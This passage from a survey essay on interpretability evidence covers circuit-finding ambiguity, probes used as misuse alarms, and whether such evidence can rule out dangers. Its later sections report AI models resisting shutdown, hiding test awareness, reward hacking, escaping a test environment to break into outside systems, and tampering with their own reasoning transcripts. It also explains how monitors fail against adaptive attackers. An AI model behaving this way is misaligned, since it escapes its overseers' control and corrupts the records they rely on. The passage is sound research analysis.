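Allowing only rotations is the most common limit, and Sutter and colleagues have good evidence that it can help. They built networks to use a known algorithm, by training them on interchange interventions as well as on ordinary examples. The task combined three comparisons, p, q and r, which can be done in two ways that always give the same answer:

(p and q) or (q and r)

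q and (p or r)

The first method computes "p and q" and "q and r" as intermediate steps, while the second computes "p or r". The researchers then tested each network for both algorithms at the layer where they had placed the variables:

| Algorithm built into the network | Its score with a rotation | Rival's score with a rotation | Rival's score with a complex map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
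| q and (p or r) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

With rotations, the correct algorithm clearly won. With complex maps, the two were practically tied.

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Small networks sometimes do store variables this way. For instance, some recurrent networks use a vector's direction to encode a symbol's identity and the vector's length to encode the symbol's position. When a rotation fails, the researcher can't tell whether the algorithm is wrong or the network stores its variables in a more complicated way. The researcher can try a more complex map, but if it succeeds, the map may have performed the computation itself rather than found it in the network. Sutter and colleagues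 call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even a successful rotation can mislead, because DAS can find directions that produce the right answer through a path the model does not normally use.

Another option is to prefer the simplest map that works. This requires a rule for how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and nobody has a principled one. For example, it is unclear whether a one-layer map that scores 90% is better evidence than an eight-layer map that scores 100%. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about the complexity of probes and never settled it.

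Testing a map on new inputs is more promising, but new sentences are not enough if they reuse names from the map's training data. The 100% scores on untrained language models came from such sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a complex map still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well, so this test distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

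Testing on new inputs would not necessarily separate two algorithms in a trained model. The experiment with p, q and r compared random lists of numbers, so practically every test input was new, and the wrong algorithm still scored almost 100%. A trained network has probably reduced each input to a few facts, such as whether p is true. A map can learn to compute any combination of those facts, and what it learns will also work on new inputs. Success on new inputs therefore rules out maps that have memorised particular names, but not maps that do part of the calculation.

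### Rival explanations of a tiny network

Limiting the map would not be enough if several explanations also pass strict tests on the neurons themselves. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

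Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true but not both are. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement.

In one search, the researchers found circuits first and then interpreted them. Of all possible subsets of the network, 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each of these, the researchers listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit. In the other search, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables. They tried two algorithms, and both achieved 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Together, the two algorithms matched the network in 159 ways.

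The explanations disagree somewhat less than these totals suggest, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, even if those neurons carry duplicate signals. The finding that two different algorithms both pass is harder to dismiss, because the test is supposed to determine which algorithm the network uses.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

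We can't extrapolate these counts to language models, which are much larger but also use their neurons for far more tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not always single out one explanation. Several circuits can tie for smallest, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, much as in the completeness test for the indirect-object circuit.

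### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Finding several circuits does not prove that a model has several mechanisms, because different circuits can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the best evidence that this happens in language models.

The researchers studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They searched for circuits separately for groups of words ranging from rare to common, running the search three times for each group in five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were consistently larger. Someone comparing the circuit diagrams might conclude that the models copy rare words differently from other words.

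The functional tests suggested otherwise. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Interchange interventions also showed that activations for rare and common words could be swapped.

To check that the tests could detect a difference when one existed, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. They first confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same tests found differences in both structure and function. The method did not examine token positions or features within a component, so it could still miss differences there.

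Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a less reassuring conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems reach decisions. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who searched for a circuit would file the same explanation. The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices that analysts make:

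- the objective used to search for the circuit
- the method of ablation
- the source of the replacement activations
- the measure of performance
- the threshold for choosing the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations of these options, 7,561 produced a circuit. Software then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers contain most of it.

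Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next, that it is small and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The measure of performance was the most influential choice, but even with it fixed, 59.4% of pairs led to different statements.

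Mahale says that the two leading statements contradict each other, but both could be true of the same model because they mostly describe circuits of different sizes. At least 2,692 of the 3,107 circuits behind the first statement had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, while the second statement describes small circuits. A small circuit may contain the late heads that write the name, while a large one also includes the many early components that supply those heads. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches found something real, but a disagreement rate of 27.1% would still give an auditor reason to worry.

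Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by checking if they got the same prompts right. They agreed almost exactly as often as chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, and circuits that are nearly guessing will not agree beyond chance, whatever mechanism the model uses. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and still failed on different prompts, which is stronger evidence against interchangeability.

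The two studies can both be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept its search method fixed and changed the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale changed the method. As Miller and colleagues showed, a different ablation can change which behaviour the experiment tests, so some of Mahale's circuits explain different behaviours. An auditor who read only the final statement could not know this. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. Those that did were spread unevenly across the four performance measures, with one accounting for 52% of them.

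### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

One remedy is to report only the parts of a circuit that keep reappearing. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee. The method repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset, runs an existing search method on the rest and counts how often that search includes each component. A component goes into the circuit if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold τ, and stays out if the share that exclude it is above τ. Otherwise the method leaves it undecided.

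They prove that, at a chosen level of confidence, these decisions would be the same for any dataset that differs from the original by up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for instance, r is 5. Any five changes to the dataset would then leave the decisions as they were.

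Discarding unstable components can also remove accidental correlations. A circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images, and in a language model they had up to 80% fewer connections with no loss of accuracy.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the method, so two search methods could produce different certified circuits. In Mahale's study, the random sample of prompts was the least important of the seven choices, and fixing it reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Those prompts followed a few templates, so the choice of examples may matter more in messier datasets. Certification also won't help if a correlation holds throughout the dataset, as when every photograph of a crocodile includes water.

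### Stating the assumptions

Econometricians who make a causal claim usually state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which their data can support the claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability papers should do the same. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that the chosen components account for all the causal paths, that the patch does not activate a dormant path, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. For DAS, one assumption is that the search finds a genuine match rather than an artefact of optimisation. High interchange-intervention accuracy does not test this assumption, as the results on untrained models show.

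Lin and Liu audited 30 papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, used a validation score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions.

The figure of 0 out of 30 is limited evidence that the papers lack such a section, because the two people who coded them worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders also agreed poorly about whether papers disclosed assumptions at all (kappa 0.26). A smaller audit of the main text of ten papers also found no dedicated section, but six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose both samples deliberately, so neither can be used to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

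Their proposal does not depend on these counts. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if it failed. They acknowledge that these statements could become boilerplate. Even so, it would help readers of a DAS paper to know that the result assumes linear storage, especially if the authors had also tried a rival algorithm.

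### When several descriptions are harmless

A defender of these methods can reply that a system may have several true descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a training program that we can describe as gradient descent, a particular version of gradient descent, or that version with a particular learning rate. All three descriptions are correct, and each is more specific than the last. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that an algorithm can match a network in more than one way, and treats different implementations of the same interpretation as equivalent.

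This reply works when one description is a coarser version of the other. On the equality task, one algorithm computes "a = b" and "c = d" and then compares the results. Another computes "a = b" and does everything else in a single step. The second algorithm just leaves out a variable, so a network that implements the first also implements the second, and the two agree wherever both make a prediction.

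Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently and make identical predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that also agree about the results of interventions. The algorithms "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" agree on every ordinary input. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can therefore use either, but the choice matters when changing the network. If an engineer disables the step that computes "p and q", the first algorithm predicts that the network will still output True when q and r are true, whereas the second has no such step to disable.

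Rival explanations are most dangerous when they agree on all the test prompts but disagree about others. Suppose that when a model recognises a harmful request, it switches on an internal signal that later layers turn into a refusal. In the test set, every harmful request happens to contain the phrase "step by step", and no harmless request does. An analyst proposes that the phrase switches on the signal. Copying the signal from one run into another changes the refusals exactly as this explanation predicts, because the signal does cause refusals and, in the test set, is on exactly when the phrase is present. The analyst's explanation and the correct one therefore both have an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

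The two explanations make opposite predictions about a harmful request without the phrase. If the analyst's explanation were right, the model would comply, so a developer who believed it might add a filter for rewordings that the model already refuses. If instead the model relied on the phrase and the analyst thought it recognised harm, the developer would expect a refusal and not get one. As with the film and restaurant reviews, the developer would need a prompt that breaks the correlation to discover either mistake.

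## When is correlational evidence enough?

Suppose the developer in the last example only wants to count the harmful requests that arrive each day. Any signal that reliably accompanies harm is enough for this, whether or not the model uses it to refuse. Correlational tools also need little compute, and researchers can run them on models too large to test part by part. Some arguments for relying on these tools are much stronger than others.

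### What assumptions add to observation

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) study systems in which other variables and unobserved background factors determine each variable. They proved that for any such system, another system produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to interventions. If the variables in the first system affect one another, we can construct the second by letting a single hidden factor set all of them directly. Every correlation stays the same, but changing one variable no longer affects the others. Collecting more observations therefore can't show which of the two systems we have.

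*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar result using different mathematics. Without assumptions, substantive causal conclusions are possible only for a set of systems that is negligible in a technical sense.

This limit applies to probes and SAEs, which learn from recorded activations alone. It matters less to someone who also has the network's weights and can run an intervention, although that person still cannot tell from the weights which activations represent a concept such as harm.

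The theorem also leaves room for causal conclusions from observations combined with assumptions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests, half of them harmful:

| | Feature high | Feature low |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| All requests refused | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The feature looks important, because the refusal rate is 48 points higher when it is high. But among harmful requests the rate is 90% either way, and among harmless ones it is 10% either way. If harm is the only thing that affects both the feature and refusal, we can calculate the result of forcing the feature high:

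p(refuse | do(high)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Forcing the feature low would give the same result as forcing it high, so the feature has no effect. We learned this without an intervention, but only by assuming that nothing besides harm affected both the feature and the outcome. The data also had to contain all four combinations of harm and feature. If the feature had been high on every harmful request and low on every harmless one, two cells of the table would be empty, and we could not have compared high and low feature values among requests of the same kind.

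### Learning concepts from what changes

That calculation requires someone to label each request as harmful or harmless. Causal representation learning tries to recover the concepts as well. Researchers assume that unobserved concepts, such as sentiment and topic, produced the data, and look for conditions under which those concepts are identifiable. Joshi and colleagues explain why such conditions are needed. An autoencoder can scramble its units with any reversible transformation and undo the transformation in its decoder, so its reconstruction is equally good whether or not each unit stands for one concept.

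Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, get their conditions from pairs of texts. In their example, one text describes a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and the other an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Three concepts differ, while the shape and the object stay the same. If an activation z is a weighted sum of the concepts' values c, so that z = Ac, then the difference between the two activations is

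z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

and the concepts that stay the same cancel out. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) rebuilds this difference from a few active units, whereas an SAE rebuilds each activation separately.

Suppose some pairs change only sentiment and others change only topic. If each concept has its own unit, every pair needs only one active unit. If the units tracked the sum and the difference of the two concepts, every pair would need two. Limiting the number of active units therefore selects the units that each track one concept. But an SSAE, like an SAE, cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

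The proof requires that, for any two concepts that vary, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first. The concepts may still be correlated overall. With such pairs, the linear relation and some technical conditions, an ideal SSAE recovers each concept's direction up to order and scale. Adding one of these directions to an activation gives the activation the model would have had if only that concept had changed in the text. The method uses the last token's final-layer activation, which determines the next word, so we can predict how this intervention would change that word before trying it.

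To test the method on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured how closely the best-matching units correlated with labelled concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. They compared it with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google, and with linear probes, which have the advantage of seeing the labels:

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept (language) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
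| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE's large advantage on correlated concepts comes from a simple dataset of single words, in which the words in each pair differed in at most one concept. On refusal, which matters more for safety, the SSAE was no better than the SAE. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do not claim that SSAEs are better in general.

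These scores are correlations, but the researchers also used the directions to change activations. A direction for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while the SAE directions did no better than simple baselines. However, when the researchers gave the SSAE more units than there were concepts, its match with the concepts fell substantially, yet steering became more accurate. Good steering may therefore depend less on separating the concepts than the theory suggests.

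A more basic objection is that researchers have to choose the concepts and can't use a theorem to check that choice. "Harm", for example, could mean the user's bad intent or the danger of the information requested, and pairs of texts that separate one of these from topic may not separate the other. Researchers also have to judge whether concepts combine linearly, which they usually do by seeing whether the results look sensible.

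Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. What we can tell apart, including concepts in a model, depends on the interactions available to us. They defend assumptions because stating them tells people what to check and what failure to expect. Someone who doubts an SSAE's sentiment unit can look for pairs in which sentiment changed and topic did not. The choice of concepts remains subjective, but other researchers can see and dispute it.

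### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

Another defence of correlational tools is that understanding a model should help us predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and prediction may not require knowing the cause. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers that classify sequences of parentheses in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024). The same group reported a larger version, with 270 models, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025).

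A model could learn either a counting rule or a nesting rule. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. In training, every sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get perfect scores with either rule. The models were then tested on sequences such as ))((, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

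Someone could examine how the models processed familiar sequences before looking at those results. A sequence breaks the nesting rule at any position where it has had more closing than opening parentheses so far. In some models, an attention head at the end of the sequence attended mainly to these positions or mainly to the others. Li and colleagues counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant sequences. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. About a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

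A simpler method, using only training settings such as the number of layers, sometimes predicted better than the heads. On randomly chosen held-out models, it had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the heads. The heads did better on models whose settings were not among the examples, scoring 0.73, while the simpler method scored 0.54, which is close to guessing.

The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Some models followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Others followed it more often, so their heads had apparently made them less likely to follow the rule, even though the presence of those heads predicted that they would follow it.

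This surprising result appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new sequences. When they classified heads on the familiar sequences instead, as anyone making a prediction would have to, removing either main type tended to reduce nesting. A second task gives a clearer example of prediction without causation. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary ("does") predicted which models would choose the right word to move, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing those heads changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

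The presence of a head can predict which rule a model follows, even if the head doesn't apply that rule, if the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the head. To establish the link between head and rule, Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on the new inputs they already knew. A developer with one new language model doesn't have such a set, and it is unclear how well a sign found in tiny models would predict the behaviour of a large one.

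The study also shows how a causal test can mislead when it uses only familiar inputs. Removing the attention patterns cut accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on the new ones. Someone who tested only familiar sequences might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

Causal evidence can still improve predictions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses interventions to find the features behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model uses the same features on unfamiliar ones. The paper reports that these features predicted errors better than non-causal features did, which is a reason to prefer causal features when both kinds are available.

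### Alarms that need only a stable correlation

Correlational tools have their best practical record in monitoring. An alarm for dangerous requests has to separate them from harmless ones, and it can do so with information that the model never uses. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks have different requirements. A yes-or-no classifier can work with features that mix several concepts, as long as some weighted combination of those features separates the two classes. Editing one fact without disturbing others requires separate features.

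In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary coding questions and legitimate security work. Their best probes classified these requests about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed.

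The older probe designs had trouble with long inputs. A simple probe scores each token and flags the input if the average is above zero. If 20 tokens of a 100-token request score 4 and the other 80 score −0.5, the average is 0.4 and the probe flags the request. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 10,000-token input and the rest score −0.5, the average falls to −0.49 and the probe doesn't flag it. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. These did better on long inputs even though the training data contained only short ones.

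They also combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the requests it scores very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

All the test sets differed in some way from the training data, so these results do not depend on seeing the same kind of request again. But Kramár and colleagues did not fully solve jailbreaks or conversations with several turns, and their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker can look for wordings that break the correlation, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

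A correlation can also shift when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that if the probe and its threshold stay the same, the AUROC often barely changes, while the false alarm rate shifts. For instance, suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every request's score by 0.5, about 3.4% of harmless requests will exceed it. The requests keep the same ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change, but false alarms more than triple.

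The paper's remedy is to estimate the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update. This caught most of the damaging updates, whereas checking the ranking missed most of them. A general test for changes in the activations also caught most of the damaging updates, but it flagged about half of the harmless ones too. None of these checks requires knowing what causes the behaviour.

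Another problem is that there may be few examples of rare kinds of misbehaviour to train on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results from combining a few positive examples with many negative ones. However, one of the tasks was spam detection, and the paper warns that success on such a simple concept does not guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment.

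The labels also limit what the evidence can show. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a language model judge labels the passages, and those it leaves unlabelled are excluded from both training and testing. If those are the ambiguous passages, the test will be easier than real use. Any mistakes the judge makes consistently will also be counted as correct answers.

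When an alarm triggers an action, the effect of that action matters as well as the alarm's accuracy. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its warnings could make the agents less successful. Association is enough to predict that an agent will fail, but whether interrupting it will help is a causal question, and answering it requires comparing runs with and without the interruption.

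### Letting correlations propose and interventions test

A more ambitious use of correlational tools is to find candidate causes, which researchers then test by changing the model. Anthropic researchers did this in a preliminary November 2025 study of what they call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 factual questions they gave it, each with two possible answers. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

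The harmful statement doesn't usually seem to have changed which answer the model represented as correct. A feature that is normally active on correct answers was weaker under harm pressure, but it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in all but 7% of cases. The attention heads that normally pick out the right answer were often attending to the wrong one, so the problem began before a later layer could have reversed the model's choice.

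Pairs of features contribute to the score that determines how much an attention head attends to a token. One feature in each pair is at the attending position, and the other is at the position it attends to. Normally, a feature for needing an answer interacts positively with the feature for a correct answer. Under harm pressure, a "refuse and redirect" feature also interacts negatively with features for harmful content.

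This can change the answer. In an invented example, the right answer normally has an attention score of 3 and the wrong one has a score of 1. If the right answer is also the more harmful one, the refusal feature might subtract 2.5 from its score and only 0.3 from the wrong answer's. The scores become 0.5 and 0.7, so the head now attends slightly more to the wrong answer.

This explanation was a hypothesis until the researchers intervened on the model. Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, which shows that changing the feature can undo nearly all of the effect on these questions. The researchers got the same result by changing only the feature's contribution at the reading position in some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that the feature acts through those heads.

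The other half of the proposed mechanism is less certain. If harmful content on the right answer repels attention, suppressing the harm feature there should also restore accuracy, but it did not consistently do so. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, in which case suppressing one feature would not be enough. They also found that the refusal feature interacts, in ways they have not yet worked out, with parts of the activation that their features failed to reconstruct.

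The study also doesn't show that the model chooses wrong answers strategically. With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give, which fits a disruption in how the model selects answers better than a consistent policy of giving the wrong one. The average could still include deliberate errors on some questions. The claim that the model "knows" the right answer is also less certain than the effect of the refusal feature, because it depends on the label given to the correct-answer feature.

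It is also unclear where the mechanism came from. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, the base model answered all the questions correctly, even with the harmful statements. Later training might have created the mechanism or made use of one that already existed. Similar interactions appeared when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but the 93% figure applies only to the two-choice questions.

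This example illustrates the division of labour, since nobody could have tried every feature in every combination of heads. But the researchers used the model's weights as well as correlations to find their candidate. They calculated from the weights which features would interact in the relevant heads, and the negative interaction they found was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. Anthropic later found that a feature's downstream connections help predict whether it will steer the model, which supports choosing candidates this way. This method still cannot find causes that the feature-finding tool missed.

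### Judging tools by what they achieve

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that researchers should worry less about whether a tool reveals a model's true parts. It recommended choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and starting with the simplest method that might work. The team calls such tasks proxy tasks because most of them use today's models as stand-ins for more advanced ones.

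The proposal came partly from the team's disappointment with SAEs. In 2024 they worked on reconstructing activations more accurately from fewer active units, but they could not say how much accuracy was enough or what an improvement would make possible. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

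Their main example of success is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This showed that the original result was unreliable, even though the researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests.

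Pragmatism in this sense still involves causal experiments. Subtracting a direction is an intervention, and Google DeepMind also recommends experiments that do not manipulate the internals directly. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is causal evidence about the model's behaviour, but it does not identify the activations involved.

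People who want a deeper science of AI criticized the proposal. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so demanding an early payoff may steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. Google DeepMind allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and then looking for a task that confirms any insight.

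Joshi and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They see the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as an example. The training data had not determined which features would carry over, so good results on that data could not show that the probes would work on unfamiliar data.

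In the Sonnet 4.5 case, according to Google DeepMind, several directions completely stopped the model from saying that it was being tested but, unlike the successful direction, did not increase blackmail in the test scenarios. A researcher who judged the directions only by what the model said about being tested would have rated them all equally. Even the increase in misaligned behaviour could have come from side effects of the intervention unrelated to recognising tests, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty. The team also warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, then miss strategic deception.

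Both sides agree that a good score on a proxy can mislead, and they disagree mainly about the remedy. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out in advance which assumptions would make a result carry over. Their case would be stronger if the theory had already predicted a failure that practical tests missed, but their main example explains a failure that other researchers had already found. On refusal, the method with the guarantee did no better than an ordinary SAE. For now, testing a tool on inputs that differ from those used to build it is better evidence than either a high proxy score or a theorem whose assumptions nobody has checked. If the tool is an alarm, those inputs should include attempts to evade it. To support a claim about what causes a behaviour, researchers also need to repeat the intervention on the new inputs, because its effect can change greatly, as it did in the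 parenthesis models.

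## Is this evidence enough for aligning more capable systems?

A probe that catches most requests for help with cyberattacks is useful even if it misses some. Aligning an AI system, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend even when nobody is checking, often takes more than a useful detector. Developers could use evidence from inside a model to notice a problem, explain an incident, change what the model tends to do, or rule out a danger, and each of these uses needs a different kind of evidence.

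### Noticing, explaining and changing

Developers can notice a problem using any signal that reliably accompanies it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such a signal for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company's probes detect reward hacking and can work as alarms whether or not the models "know" they are cheating.

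Explaining an incident means answering a counterfactual question about one run, such as whether an agent would still have broken into a network if it had represented the network as real. To answer it, an investigator needs the model, a record of the run and a way to identify the activations that carry that representation. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could therefore test an explanation by changing the model's activations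 and rerunning it.

The transcripts were also less reliable than they looked. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them, and METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful attempts.

To change what a model tends to do, an intervention has to keep working in situations nobody has tested. Removing a refusal direction changes refusals on the tested prompts, but a developer also needs to know whether the change lasts through jailbreaks and further training, and what else it alters. Developers may not need to know the mechanism, since Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices just by changing the training text.

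### Why ruling out a danger is harder

Ruling out a danger means making a claim about causes that nobody has found. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, and a detection method catches a share s of those cases. The chance of finding nothing in n runs is

(1 − ps)ⁿ

If the method finds nothing in n runs and catches a fraction s of cases, we can be 95% confident that p, the fraction of runs with the misbehaviour, is below about 3/(ns). With 10,000 runs, that limit is about 0.03% if the method catches 90% of cases, and 3% if it catches 1%. If the method cannot detect this kind of misbehaviour at all, s is zero and finding nothing puts no limit on p, however many runs the researchers examine. Researchers can estimate s for a known kind of misbehaviour by planting examples, but they can't do this for an unknown kind.

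Finding some harmful mechanisms doesn't show how many remain. We could estimate the total the way ecologists estimate an animal population, from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one tool finds 20 mechanisms, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first tool found 80% of the second tool's mechanisms, which suggests that its 20 are about 80% of all the harmful mechanisms, for a total of 25. This estimate assumes that whether one tool misses a mechanism doesn't depend on whether the other does. If both tools can find a mechanism only when it is active on the test prompts, they will both miss every dormant one, and the estimate will be 25 however many dormant mechanisms there are.

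Even searching text for a known kind of event is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

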